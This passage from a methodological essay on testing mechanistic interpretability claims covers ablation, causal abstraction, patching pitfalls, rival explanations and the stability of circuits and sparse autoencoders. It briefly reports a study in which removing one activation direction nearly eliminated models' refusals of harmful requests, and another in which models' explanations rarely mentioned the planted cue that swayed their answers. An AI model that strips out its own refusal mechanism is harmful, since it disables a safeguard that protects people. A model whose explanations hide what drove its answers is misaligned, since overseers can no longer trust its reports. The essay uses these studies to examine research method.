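|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. The subset is there to deal with redundancy. If the circuit contains both A and B, removing one head from A changes nothing, because B covers for it. Once B has gone, the model can't do without that head.

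Completeness fails if one subset produces a large gap, but minimality needs only one favourable subset for each component. A researcher who tries enough subsets may find one that makes an irrelevant head look slightly useful. She can guard against this by running the same search on heads outside the circuit and comparing their best results with those of heads inside it.

### Specificity

A part can be necessary for a behaviour because it is necessary for nearly everything. Ablating a head that the model needs in order to process English would also ruin its answers about landmarks. Barez and colleagues measure specificity as

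specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of effects on the target and control behaviours

Suppose that ablating a head lowers performance by 1.6 on landmarks, 0.2 on verb agreement and 0.2 on closing brackets. The head's specificity, meaning the landmark task's share of the total drop, is 1.6 / 2.0, or 80%. Adding ten control tasks that each drop by 0.2 would lower the specificity to 1.6 / 4.0, or 40%, although the head is the same, so the separate effects are more informative than the score.

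The choice of control tasks matters more than their number. If a head is labelled "moves the landmark's city", showing that intervening on it leaves verb agreement and brackets unaffected is weak evidence for the label, because those tasks have so little to do with landmarks. Naming a landmark's country, or the city where a person was born, would be a better test. If the head matters just as much for birthplaces, it may still be an important part of the mechanism, but the label is too narrow.

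### Swapping information instead of removing it

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that ablation studies test whether a model uses a concept, but don't describe how. To learn how, researchers can perform interchange interventions (the paper treats this as another name for activation patching) and compare the network with a simple algorithm it supposedly follows.

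In the main example, a network receives two pairs of shapes and should output "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Given two triangles, then a triangle and a square, it finds one match and one mismatch, so it outputs "false".

The researcher then takes another input, whose first pair doesn't match, and copies the activations that supposedly record the result for that pair into the original run. She makes the same change in the algorithm, which now has two mismatches and outputs "true". If the network also switches to "true", it has given the right answer for a combination of pairs that it wasn't given as input. Like the swap from Texas to California in Claude, this result is hard to explain as mere damage to the network.

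The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every such pair of matching interventions leads to the same output. Real networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the two outputs match. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses this accuracy to measure how faithfully an algorithm describes a model.

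*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) observes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to test. The choice can inflate the score. Suppose that 80 of 100 swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Swapping a component with no role in the task would give the right result on all 80. An accuracy of 90% could therefore mean that the account was right about only 10 of the 20 swaps that should have changed the answer. Researchers should report the results for those 20 separately. As with any patch, even a swap that produces the predicted answer may do so through a pathway that is usually dormant.

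Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces a model's activations with those from inputs that the researcher's hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should stay the same. Geiger and colleagues note that this involves intervening on every connection in the network, including those inside the circuit. The hypothesis therefore has to be right about both which components the circuit contains and which differences between inputs do not matter within it.

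Suppose the hypothesis is that a head carries only the landmark's city. The Louvre and the Eiffel Tower are both in Paris, so replacing the head's output on an Eiffel Tower prompt with its output on a Louvre prompt should not change the model's answer. The researcher makes this replacement, and the model still answers "Paris", as predicted. But it would also answer "Paris" if the head carried the landmark's identity and later layers looked up the city, so the result does not show where the look-up happens.

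### Checking the steps in between

The two accounts of the head disagree about an intermediate quantity, so the researcher has to examine that quantity as well as the final answer. If the head carries the city, its outputs for the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower should be nearly interchangeable at every later step, but if it carries the landmark, they should differ until the look-up. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving such predictions from each rival account, including where an effect should appear and which quantities should stay the same.

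*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into four axioms that the account has to satisfy, each with some error rate ε. The paper divides both the network and the proposed algorithm into matching steps and uses two translations, one from activations to the algorithm's symbols and one from symbols back to activations.

| | One step at a time | All steps up to this point |
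|---|---|---|
| The algorithm predicts the network's internal state | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| The network's output stays the same when the algorithm's result replaces its own | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The right-hand column is there because small errors can add up. If an account has ten steps and each is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the account is wrong at some step for half the inputs. Palumbo and colleagues criticise the usual tests, including interchange intervention accuracy and causal scrubbing, for comparing outputs without directly checking that the internal states match.

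They tried the axioms on a small transformer that they had trained on 2-SAT, a type of logic problem. Each problem is a list of ten clauses such as "x is true or y is false", and the network has to determine whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. Each problem has at most five variables, so there are at most 32 assignments to consider. The network was right on 99.76% of test problems.

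According to their account, the first part of the network reads the text as a list of clauses. In the second part, 34 neurons check the problem against various assignments, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is strongly active. In the simpler of their two descriptions of the neurons, each neuron has a list of assignments and responds to problems that at least one of them would satisfy. The more complicated description uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active.

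| Description of the neurons | Problems on which it gets the neurons' states wrong | Problems on which substituting it changes the network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists | about 31% | about 0.3% |
| Decision trees | about 18% | about 1.3% |

A researcher who compared only outputs would have preferred the simple lists, although they are much worse at predicting what the neurons do. This is the best argument for checking internal states separately. The simple lists are adequate for a paper that claims only to predict the network's answers, but a paper that claims to describe individual neurons should use the trees and report that they still get at least one of the 34 neurons wrong on nearly a fifth of problems.

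The error rates also depend on the translations. The account of the first part matched perfectly on the test problems when "x or y" counted as the same clause as "y or x", but its error rate was about 85% when the order had to match. Ignoring the order is reasonable, since the order makes no logical difference and hardly affects the second part of the network. Palumbo and colleagues also had to set active neurons to an artificially high value when translating symbols back into activations. Without this, substituting the decision trees changed about 25% of the network's answers. They report these choices openly, whereas giving only the best error rates would make the account look more exact than it is.

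### How the parts work together

We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues give an example from research on mice, in which both halves of a motor area become active before the animal moves. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, the activity was disturbed but soon returned to its usual pattern. When they silenced both halves, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either half could therefore maintain the pattern and help the other recover it.

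A researcher can learn similar things by ablating two groups of heads separately and then together. Suppose removing both lowers performance by 2.0. If removing either one alone does almost nothing, each can replace the other. If removing each alone lowers performance by 1.0, they contribute separately. If removing either alone lowers it by 2.0, the model needs both, perhaps because one feeds the other. When a paper reports only single ablations, readers can't distinguish two redundant groups from two that do nothing.

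*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy to sort claims by the type of causal question they answer. Its example is a model that refuses harmful requests. Observation can show an association, for example that certain activations predict refusal. Intervention can show that changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim is about a single case, for example that a certain change would have made the model refuse a prompt it actually answered. Evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher level.

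This scheme helps check whether a paper's wording claims more than its interventions tested. For example, "Ablating this circuit reduces refusals on our prompts" reports the result of an intervention, but "This is the refusal mechanism" implies that no other circuit would have had the same effect, which the ablation didn't test.

A researcher can test a simple counterfactual about a network by rerunning the same prompt with one set of activations changed and seeing whether the model refuses. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without specially controlled data, which seems too pessimistic for these simple cases. It is harder to show that the intervention changed the model's estimate of how harmful the request was, and not its representation of something that usually accompanies harmful requests, such as an aggressive tone.

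### What long acquaintance with a network adds

All these tests assess internal validity. Guba's techniques for credibility, such as prolonged engagement, are meant to establish much the same thing through close familiarity with the case. For causal claims about a network, interventions catch the more serious errors. A researcher could record from a head for a year without discovering that its output doesn't affect the rest of the model, or watch a backup head on thousands of prompts without learning that it would take over if another head failed.

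Interventions are less useful for showing whether a researcher has chosen the right prompts and components. Wang and colleagues named their backup heads for their behavior on one kind of sentence, where these heads copied the right name only after the researchers ablated the main heads. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the same heads sometimes copy names in the intact model. Repeating the ablations on the original sentences could not have revealed this, but observing the heads on novels, emails and computer code might have.

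Studying one model for a long time can also help researchers correct their choice of which units to test. Hu and colleagues cite research on the prefrontal cortex in which scientists could still decode task information after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. Researchers who tested only the selective neurons would have missed the information in the others, and someone who patches only the attention heads that look interesting could miss information in the same way.

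Rushing and Nanda warn that ablation can put a model into a state that no input would ever produce. A researcher who knows the usual range of a head's output can also tell when an intervention has pushed the output far outside that range, and can treat the result with suspicion even if it supports her account.

The two approaches are most similar in their search for counterexamples. Guba's negative case analysis and Wang and colleagues' greedy search both look for conditions under which an account fails. The greedy search is faster and isn't affected by whether a researcher likes the account, but it can only remove components from the circuit it is given, so someone still has to think of testing a sentence with three names to discover that the circuit fails on it.

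## Ruling out rival explanations and overstated names

An explanation of a network can pass every test its authors run and still be wrong or incomplete, because a rival explanation may predict the same results. One example comes from a task small enough for researchers to check every possible input.

### One network, two algorithms

A permutation of five objects is a way of rearranging them, and there are 120 in all. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Permutations combined this way form what mathematicians call a group, so the task is called group multiplication. The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it adds a number that depends on one permutation to a number that depends on the other, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

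Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. A representation of a group, written ρ, gives every permutation a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Clock arithmetic works the same way: every number on the clock corresponds to a rotation, and adding numbers means combining rotations. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

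1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. The score is highest when c is the right answer.

The network the researchers studied most closely seemed to use two representations. One assigns each permutation 1 or −1, and the other, called the standard representation, assigns it a 4 × 4 matrix. Scores predicted from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's outputs. The network's stored numbers for each permutation could have spread over 120 dimensions but used only the 17 that the two representations require. When the researchers ablated the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard ρ(ab), the network's error rose from almost nothing to worse than random guessing.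 Ablating the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) changed nothing, as the algorithm predicts.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks of the same design on the same task and found a different algorithm. Suppose a neuron tracks whether the combined permutation moves an object from position 1 to position 5. This happens only if the first permutation moves the object from 1 to some position k and the second moves it from k to 5. The first permutation adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the neuron's input, depending on where it sends position 1. The second subtracts one of the same values, depending on which position it sends to 5. The two values cancel if and only if both permutations involve the same k, so if the neuron is active, the object can't have gone from 1 to 5. With neurons for all 25 pairs of positions, the network can find the answer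 by elimination.

All permutations that send position 1 to the same place form a coset, and they have the same effect on this neuron. Other neurons used other kinds of coset. In more than 99% of neurons, sorting the permutations into cosets reduced the variation in the neuron's input, usually to almost nothing.

Stander and colleagues tested this account with interventions. Reversing the sign of one of the two numbers each neuron adds should stop them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both should make no difference, and accuracy stayed at 100%. They also replaced the rule that sets negative sums to zero with one that makes them positive, so a neuron would respond whenever its inputs failed to cancel. The network's error fell, as they expected.

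### Why both accounts passed, and what reconciled them

Most of the evidence for matrix multiplication also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues showed that the number of cosets two permutations share correlates with the trace in step 3, so the outputs can match Chughtai and colleagues' predictions even if the network never multiplies matrices. They looked for the matrices and the multiplication in their own networks and found them only for the representation that uses 1 and −1.

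The coset account had the same weakness. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and got results in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it.

Wu and colleagues found that the neurons had both of the reported properties, and that the two together imply a more specific structure. The matrices of the standard representation act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced points, and each matrix merely shuffles those points, much as turning a tetrahedron shuffles its corners. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, b and b′. For inputs x and y, the network scores a possible answer z by

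score(z) = − Σ [b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′] × max(0, a · (b − b′))

where the sum runs over all pairs and a is a fixed vector. If z is right, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ leaves everything in place. The bracket is then large only when b and b′ are the same point, and those pairs have a weight of zero. If z is wrong, the matrix moves some points onto others, so large brackets coincide with positive weights and lower the score.

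This explains each research team's findings. The weights contain entries of the representation's matrices, and the weights are constant on cosets because all the permutations in a coset move a given point to the same place. It also explains why the networks in Chughtai and colleagues' results learned the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The other representation needs at least ten points instead of five, and therefore 100 neurons instead of 25.

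To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned them into programs that calculate a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Each program builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes, and calculates the right answer's lead over its closest competitor. It then calculates how far the real network's outputs could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than that difference, the real network must also get that input right. Checking all 14,400 inputs directly would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a program is informative about the explanation only if it runs faster than that.

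Across 100 networks, the coset program never guaranteed accuracy above 0%. The program based on the combined account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. It took about a third as long as checking every input. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the program's assumptions may have been too pessimistic. But a high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because a badly wrong description of the network could not have produced it.

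Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this dispute to argue for continuous public review of interpretability results. They call the two earlier accounts partly correct but incomparable. "Incomparable" seems too strong, since Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights for one input have the new structure exactly when they have both properties found earlier. Later papers still use both vocabularies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) explains related networks through cosets, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains them through representations.

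The problem emerged because other researchers retrained the networks and disagreed. This is triangulation between investigators, one of Guba's techniques, and it was more useful here than more ablations by either original group would have been.

### How many explanations fit one network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can single out one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, where an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the standards researchers use.

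Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in many ways, such as checking for "A or B, but not both" or for "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own. For each circuit, an average of 535.8 ways of reading its neurons as logic gates fitted. They also started with two algorithms and searched for parts of the network that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, with some for each algorithm.

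As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The circuit counts are high partly because the test was lenient and only required a circuit to give the right answers. Wang and colleagues' tests for missing and surplus components would probably reject many of the 85. But the 159 matches passed a stricter causal test, and Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either. Nobody knows how the counts would change for a language model, where it is impossible to enumerate every candidate. Méloux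 and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models has to show why.

Having several valid explanations may not be a defect. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to help people predict or control the network. That standard is reasonable when the explanations predict the same results for anything a user might do. But if one account places the city in layer 10 and another in layer 15, someone who plans to edit layer 10 needs to know which is right. Explanations that look incompatible may also describe different properties of the same weights, as the group-multiplication dispute shows, so researchers should check that two accounts conflict before trying to eliminate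 one.

### Translations that do the work themselves

Interchange interventions depend on a translation between the network's activations and the steps of an algorithm. Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that causal abstraction becomes trivial if there are no limits on this translation. Suppose a layer's activations differ for every landmark, but the network has not yet computed any cities. A flexible enough translation could contain its own list of landmarks and their cities. It would map the Colosseum's activations to "Rome", and the researcher would attribute the translation's look-up to the network. When she set the city to "Paris", the translation could supply whichever activations made the network answer "Paris".

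Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only simple translations, such as reading the city from a single direction. This restriction relies on an assumption about how the network stores information, and Lan and colleagues conclude that auditors have to examine such assumptions too. If a translation works equally well on a network with random weights, its success is not evidence that the trained network has learned the algorithm.

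Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warned that patching along even a single direction can activate a dormant pathway, so that the patch works but the explanation misdescribes how the model normally operates. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for Rome and −1 for Paris, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but any change to it would change the answer. A Colosseum prompt gives (1, 0) and an Eiffel Tower prompt gives (−1, 0).

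A researcher searches for a direction that changes the answer and finds the diagonal, which combines the two numbers equally. To patch along it, she replaces only the part of the Colosseum activation on the diagonal and keeps the rest. The result is (0, −1). The answer changes because the second number has changed, even though neither prompt changes that number on its own. The direction predicts the city and patching along it changes the answer, but the model doesn't use it to find the city.

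She can detect this particular problem by patching both numbers, which gives (−1, 0) and leaves the answer unchanged. She can also notice that −1 lies outside the second number's normal range.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who defend a method that searches for such directions, replied in part that its explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate a model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute is resolved once both sides state what they want from an explanation. That works for someone who only wants to change the model's answer. But the claim that "the model stores the city here" is about how the model normally works, and a patch that works through a dormant pathway does not support it.

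### Enough heads, and no fewer

Some claims have far more alternatives to rule out than others. A researcher can show that three heads are enough by finding one set of three that works, but to show that no smaller set is enough, they must show that every smaller set fails.

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared how many interventions it takes to show that a small set of heads is sufficient with how many it takes to rule such sets out, in seven language models. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from another prompt, and counted the set as sufficient if the model switched to the other prompt's answer more than a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. They tested 223 claims that some set of at most a given number of heads was sufficient, and established 220 of them with a 5% risk of error, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions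 for each. Showing that no single head in a model was sufficient took about 1,000 interventions, and showing the same for every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. The number of sets grows quickly with their size, from 56,280 pairs in a model with 336 heads to more than six million sets of three.

The number of interventions needed also depends on how close the best set's success rate is to the threshold. It grows with the inverse square of the gap, so showing that a set exceeds 90% takes roughly four times as many interventions if the set succeeds 91% of the time instead of 92%.

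Researchers often skip this work and report only the score of the best set they found. If they tried many sets on the same prompts, that score was probably inflated by luck. He and colleagues simulated cases in which the best set fell half a percentage point short of the threshold. Taking its score at face value led to a false claim of success 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

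If a paper shows that a set of three heads is sufficient and that no pair is, it has established the size of the smallest sufficient set, but other sets of three might also work. It should therefore call its set "a sufficient set" rather than "the circuit".

### Controls that remove only the claimed information

A control helps rule out a rival explanation only if that explanation predicts the same result for the control as for the intervention being tested. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes controls that remove the information the claim is about but keep everything else about the intervention as similar as possible.

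The study tests whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused that answer. Before each multiple-choice question, the model reads a sentence saying that an expert chose a certain option, always an incorrect one. In three models, this sentence raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, the explanations attributed the answer to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases. The models might still have used the information about the expert internally while writing the explanation, so the study looked for evidence of that.

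| Evidence | Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | These components matter for all text | Test other components of the same kind, in the same layers and of similar general importance |
| Patching in activations from the answer changes the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Patch in activations from a prompt where the expert chose another option, and from a neutral prompt of the same length |
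| A direction predicts which option the expert chose | The information is present but unused | Fit a direction by the same procedure after shuffling the labels, and compare the effects of intervening on each |

The last control, a direction fitted to shuffled labels, was the most revealing. In one model, a direction predicted the expert's choice very accurately, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction with similar geometry. Many papers would have stopped at that comparison. But the shuffled labels contained no information about the expert's choice, and the direction fitted to them still produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect came from something other than the expert's choice.

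A study that fails such a control hasn't established its claim, but the claim could still be true, because the model might use the information through a route the study did not test. Passing isn't conclusive either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real intervention and its control had changed the activations by different amounts, and the prompts being compared differed in more than one way. Eftekharizadeh reports both problems next to the positive result, so readers can see which rival explanations remain.

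### Names that claim too much

Naming a mechanism can add a claim that no experiment tested. Chughtai and colleagues measured how well neuron activity matched the entries of a product matrix, but "the network multiplies matrices" is also a claim about how the network produces that activity. Stander and colleagues disputed that claim, though they also found that the weights were concentrated on particular representations.

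Cronbach and Meehl assess construct validity by asking what else should be true if a name fits. The table applies this approach to three tempting names.

| Name | What the measurement may show | What the name also predicts |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A simple probe can read the positions of the pieces on a board from the activations | Moving a piece in the activations changes the network's choice of moves as the rules require, even in unusual positions |
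| Knowledge neuron | Editing this neuron changes how the model completes one sentence about the Colosseum | The edit also changes paraphrases and consequences, such as the country, and leaves other landmarks alone |
| Refusal mechanism | Removing this direction stops most refusals | The direction responds to whatever makes the model refuse, and refusals do not return by another route |

Until researchers have tested the predictions in the last column, they should use a narrower name. "Linearly decodable board state" means that the information is present and can be read out linearly. "A site where an edit works" does not imply that the model stores the fact there, because editing a component after the storage site could change the answer just as well.

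A careful study of refusal by He and colleagues overstates its finding in the abstract. Removing one direction reduced five models' refusals of harmful requests from between 65 and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made them refuse nearly all harmless requests. This is excellent evidence that the direction can control refusal. In the abstract, the researchers say they certified "a refusal mechanism", but their experiments do not show what the direction represents or how the model computes it.

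Experimental criteria are more useful here than Guba's, because member checking has no counterpart for a network and a detailed record of how the researcher chose a name won't show whether the name fits.

### Testing an account against its rivals

A researcher should first list the rival explanations. Suppose she believes a head carries the landmark's city to the end of the prompt. The head might instead carry the landmark's identity, which later layers use to look up the city. It might copy any city that appears in the landmark's name, or make all city names more likely. She should ask a colleague, preferably one who doubts her explanation, to add to the list.

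She then needs a test for which the rival explanations predict different results. Asking for the city won't separate the Louvre from the Eiffel Tower, since both are in Paris. But she can ask when the Louvre opened (1793) and patch in the head's output from an Eiffel Tower prompt. The answer should stay the same if the head carries only the city, but may change to 1889, the year the Eiffel Tower opened, if it carries the landmark.

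She should next look for negative cases, such as the London Bridge that now stands in Lake Havasu City, Arizona. If the model correctly answers that this bridge is in Arizona, but the head's output still points to London, the head is copying the name. She should search for such cases deliberately, because a random sample of landmarks will contain very few of them.

A negative case can also be a whole network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* began with the hypothesis that networks doing clock arithmetic would use exact cosets wherever the size of the clock allowed it. The networks often had only one such component, alongside others that did not fit, so the researchers replaced exact cosets with approximate ones. This revision is negative case analysis as Guba describes it. A broader account is also harder to refute, so it needs testing on networks that played no part in the revision.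 Wu and colleagues inspected the networks for which their program gave no guarantee and found that many departed from their account in specific ways, such as missing pairs of points. Average accuracy alone would have hidden these departures, because the networks solved the task.

Some results should change the researcher's mind more than others. Social scientists who use process tracing, a method for tracing the causes of a single event, distinguish two kinds of test. An account has to pass a hoop test to survive, but passing doesn't prove much. For example, a suspect must have been in town on the day of the crime, but so were many other people. A smoking-gun test is the reverse. Finding the suspect holding the gun is strong evidence of guilt, but not finding him with it hardly clears him.

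The difference comes from how probable a result is under each account:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result if the account is true) / P(result if the rival is true)

Suppose the researcher initially thinks that her account and its only rival are equally likely. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Test | Chance of passing if the account is true | Chance of passing if the rival is true | Belief in the account after a pass | Belief in the account after a fail |
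|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Ablating the head is a hoop test for the claim that it carries the city. The claim becomes doubtful if ablation has no effect and she has ruled out self-repair. If ablation does have an effect, the claim remains possible, but so does nearly every rival explanation on her list. A change in the model's answer from 1793 to 1889 would be a smoking gun for the claim that the head carries the landmark, because carrying only "Paris" would not explain that year. No change would be weaker evidence against the claim, since the layers that look up dates might not read from this head.

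The hardest probability to estimate is the chance of passing the test if the rival explanation is true. Stander and colleagues thought the matrix account did not predict the improvement from changing how neurons treat negative sums, which would make that improvement close to a smoking gun for cosets. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and their results suggest that the chance of passing without cosets was much higher than it seemed. Historians can only guess at such a probability, but researchers who study networks can often measure it by building or training a network in which their account is false and running the same test there.

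## Repeating the analysis and leaving a record others can check

A test can distinguish between two explanations only if it gives much the same result each time someone runs it. Suppose a researcher reports that twelve heads in GPT-2 small carry information about the Colosseum's city to the end of the prompt. Before asking what those heads do, a reader should ask whether a second attempt would pick out the same twelve.

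### Three ways to repeat an analysis

In a rerun, a researcher runs the same code on the same network with the same prompts and settings. In a varied run, the researcher changes a choice that could reasonably have been different, such as the prompts, the source of the patched activations, the measure of success or the seed of an auxiliary method. In a fresh analysis, another researcher starts again from the network and the question, without the original code or conclusions. Lan and colleagues call exact repetition "replication" and repetition under varied conditions "reproduction", but usage differs, so authors should state what they repeated.

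| Repetition | Criterion | Errors it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Reliability | Missing files, undocumented settings, unstable numerical steps |
| Varied run, where the choice is arbitrary (which prompts happened to be sampled, which seed) | Reliability | Results that depend on luck |
| Varied run, where the choice alters the question (which prompt supplies the patch, which measure) | Dependability | Results that hold under one setting, reported as if they held under all |
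| Fresh analysis | Confirmability | Conclusions that come from the analyst's expectations |

Varied runs appear twice because a result can change for two reasons. If the researcher draws a thousand new landmark prompts from the same template and finds different heads, the difference is measurement error. If she patches from a Louvre prompt instead of an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt, she has asked a different question, and both answers may be correct. Guba's dependability criterion requires her to trace the different result to the change of prompt.

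A successful rerun proves little, because it repeats any mistake in the code and leaves out the analyses that the researcher tried but didn't publish.

### Circuits that change with the analyst's choices

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) examines the choices behind activation patching. Lan and colleagues cite it for the finding that the outcome depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, the altered prompt used for comparison. They add that switching between logits and probabilities can reverse the ranking of components.

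Suppose the model chooses only between "Rome" and "Paris". On one set of prompts, ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 2.0 and the probability of "Rome" from 95% to 72%. On another set, ablating head B lowers the logit difference by 1.5 and the probability from 50% to 18%. Head A has the larger effect on logits, but head B has the larger effect on probability, and both measures are valid.

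Automated methods build many such choices into one procedure. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection without having to patch them one at a time. They ran it and its variants on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The three tasks were finding the indirect object, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than one in the prompt.

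They measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index:

J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one

Two circuits of 25 connections each that share 18 have 32 distinct connections between them, so their overlap is 18/32, or 0.56. Méloux and colleagues found about the same average overlap (0.561) when they resampled the prompts at random, with replacement, and repeated the search. The average was higher when they used new datasets of the same general kind (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). Oddly, resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than rewording the prompts did. This may be partly because the averages cover different tasks, since the study did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts.

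Changing the method's settings had a larger effect. On the task about years, one setting produced a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama, and another produced a circuit of 10. Their overlap was 0.086, which corresponds to three shared connections. Yet the two circuits' answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so this measure of faithfulness gives no reason to prefer either circuit.

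The results for indirect objects are less informative because every circuit found for the task in that Llama model disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Instability among circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour is a fault in the method, but it is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

To find out where the instability came from, Méloux and colleagues also measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small. A connection's effect varied across prompts, with a standard deviation often about half its mean. The gradient estimates were noisier, with standard deviations often above the mean.

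Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, a thousand independent prompts give a standard error of under 2% of the mean. But the method then has to include or exclude each connection. If it keeps the top 25, and the 25th and 26th have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can swap them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their index treats all connections as equally important, so it could be low even when a circuit's most important connections are stable and only the minor ones vary. Researchers can show which connections are stable by reporting how often each one appears across resamples, along with the average overlap.

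Researchers can remove some sources of this variation. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) introduced a search method called CEAP and compared it with a standard one on samples of 1,000 prompts from a set of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits varied less between samples and were about as faithful. The study also found that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits, so it analysed each template separately. If a researcher mixes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Which city has the Colosseum?", the circuit may change from sample to sample because the proportions of the two templates change.

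Results can also depend on the strength of the intervention. Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the token embeddings, at amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most at an amplitude of around 0.2. They recommend reporting results across a range of strengths, because components that matter at only one strength may be artefacts.

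One proposed standard, explicitly tentative, is to call a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.8 means they share about 89% of their connections. The threshold is still useful, because a researcher whose circuit falls short has to explain why.

### Sparse autoencoders that disagree about one network

A sparse autoencoder has its own random starting point, so researchers can keep the network fixed and change only the autoencoder's seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this using autoencoders with about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw similar disagreement in several layers of three language models.

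TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, depended more on the seed than an older type did, even when both had equally few active features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations but shouldn't count as a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

Leask and colleagues (2025) changed the size of the dictionary instead. As Lin and Liu describe their results, about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. This is less troubling than disagreement between seeds, since a larger dictionary has room for distinctions that a smaller one must leave out. But Leask and colleagues also found that features of the larger autoencoder could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one. An "ancient Rome" feature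 might combine "Rome" and "antiquity", so a researcher can't assume that a feature is a basic unit.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, asked which features come back. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. Two features counted as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 46 degrees. For each feature in one autoencoder, they estimated

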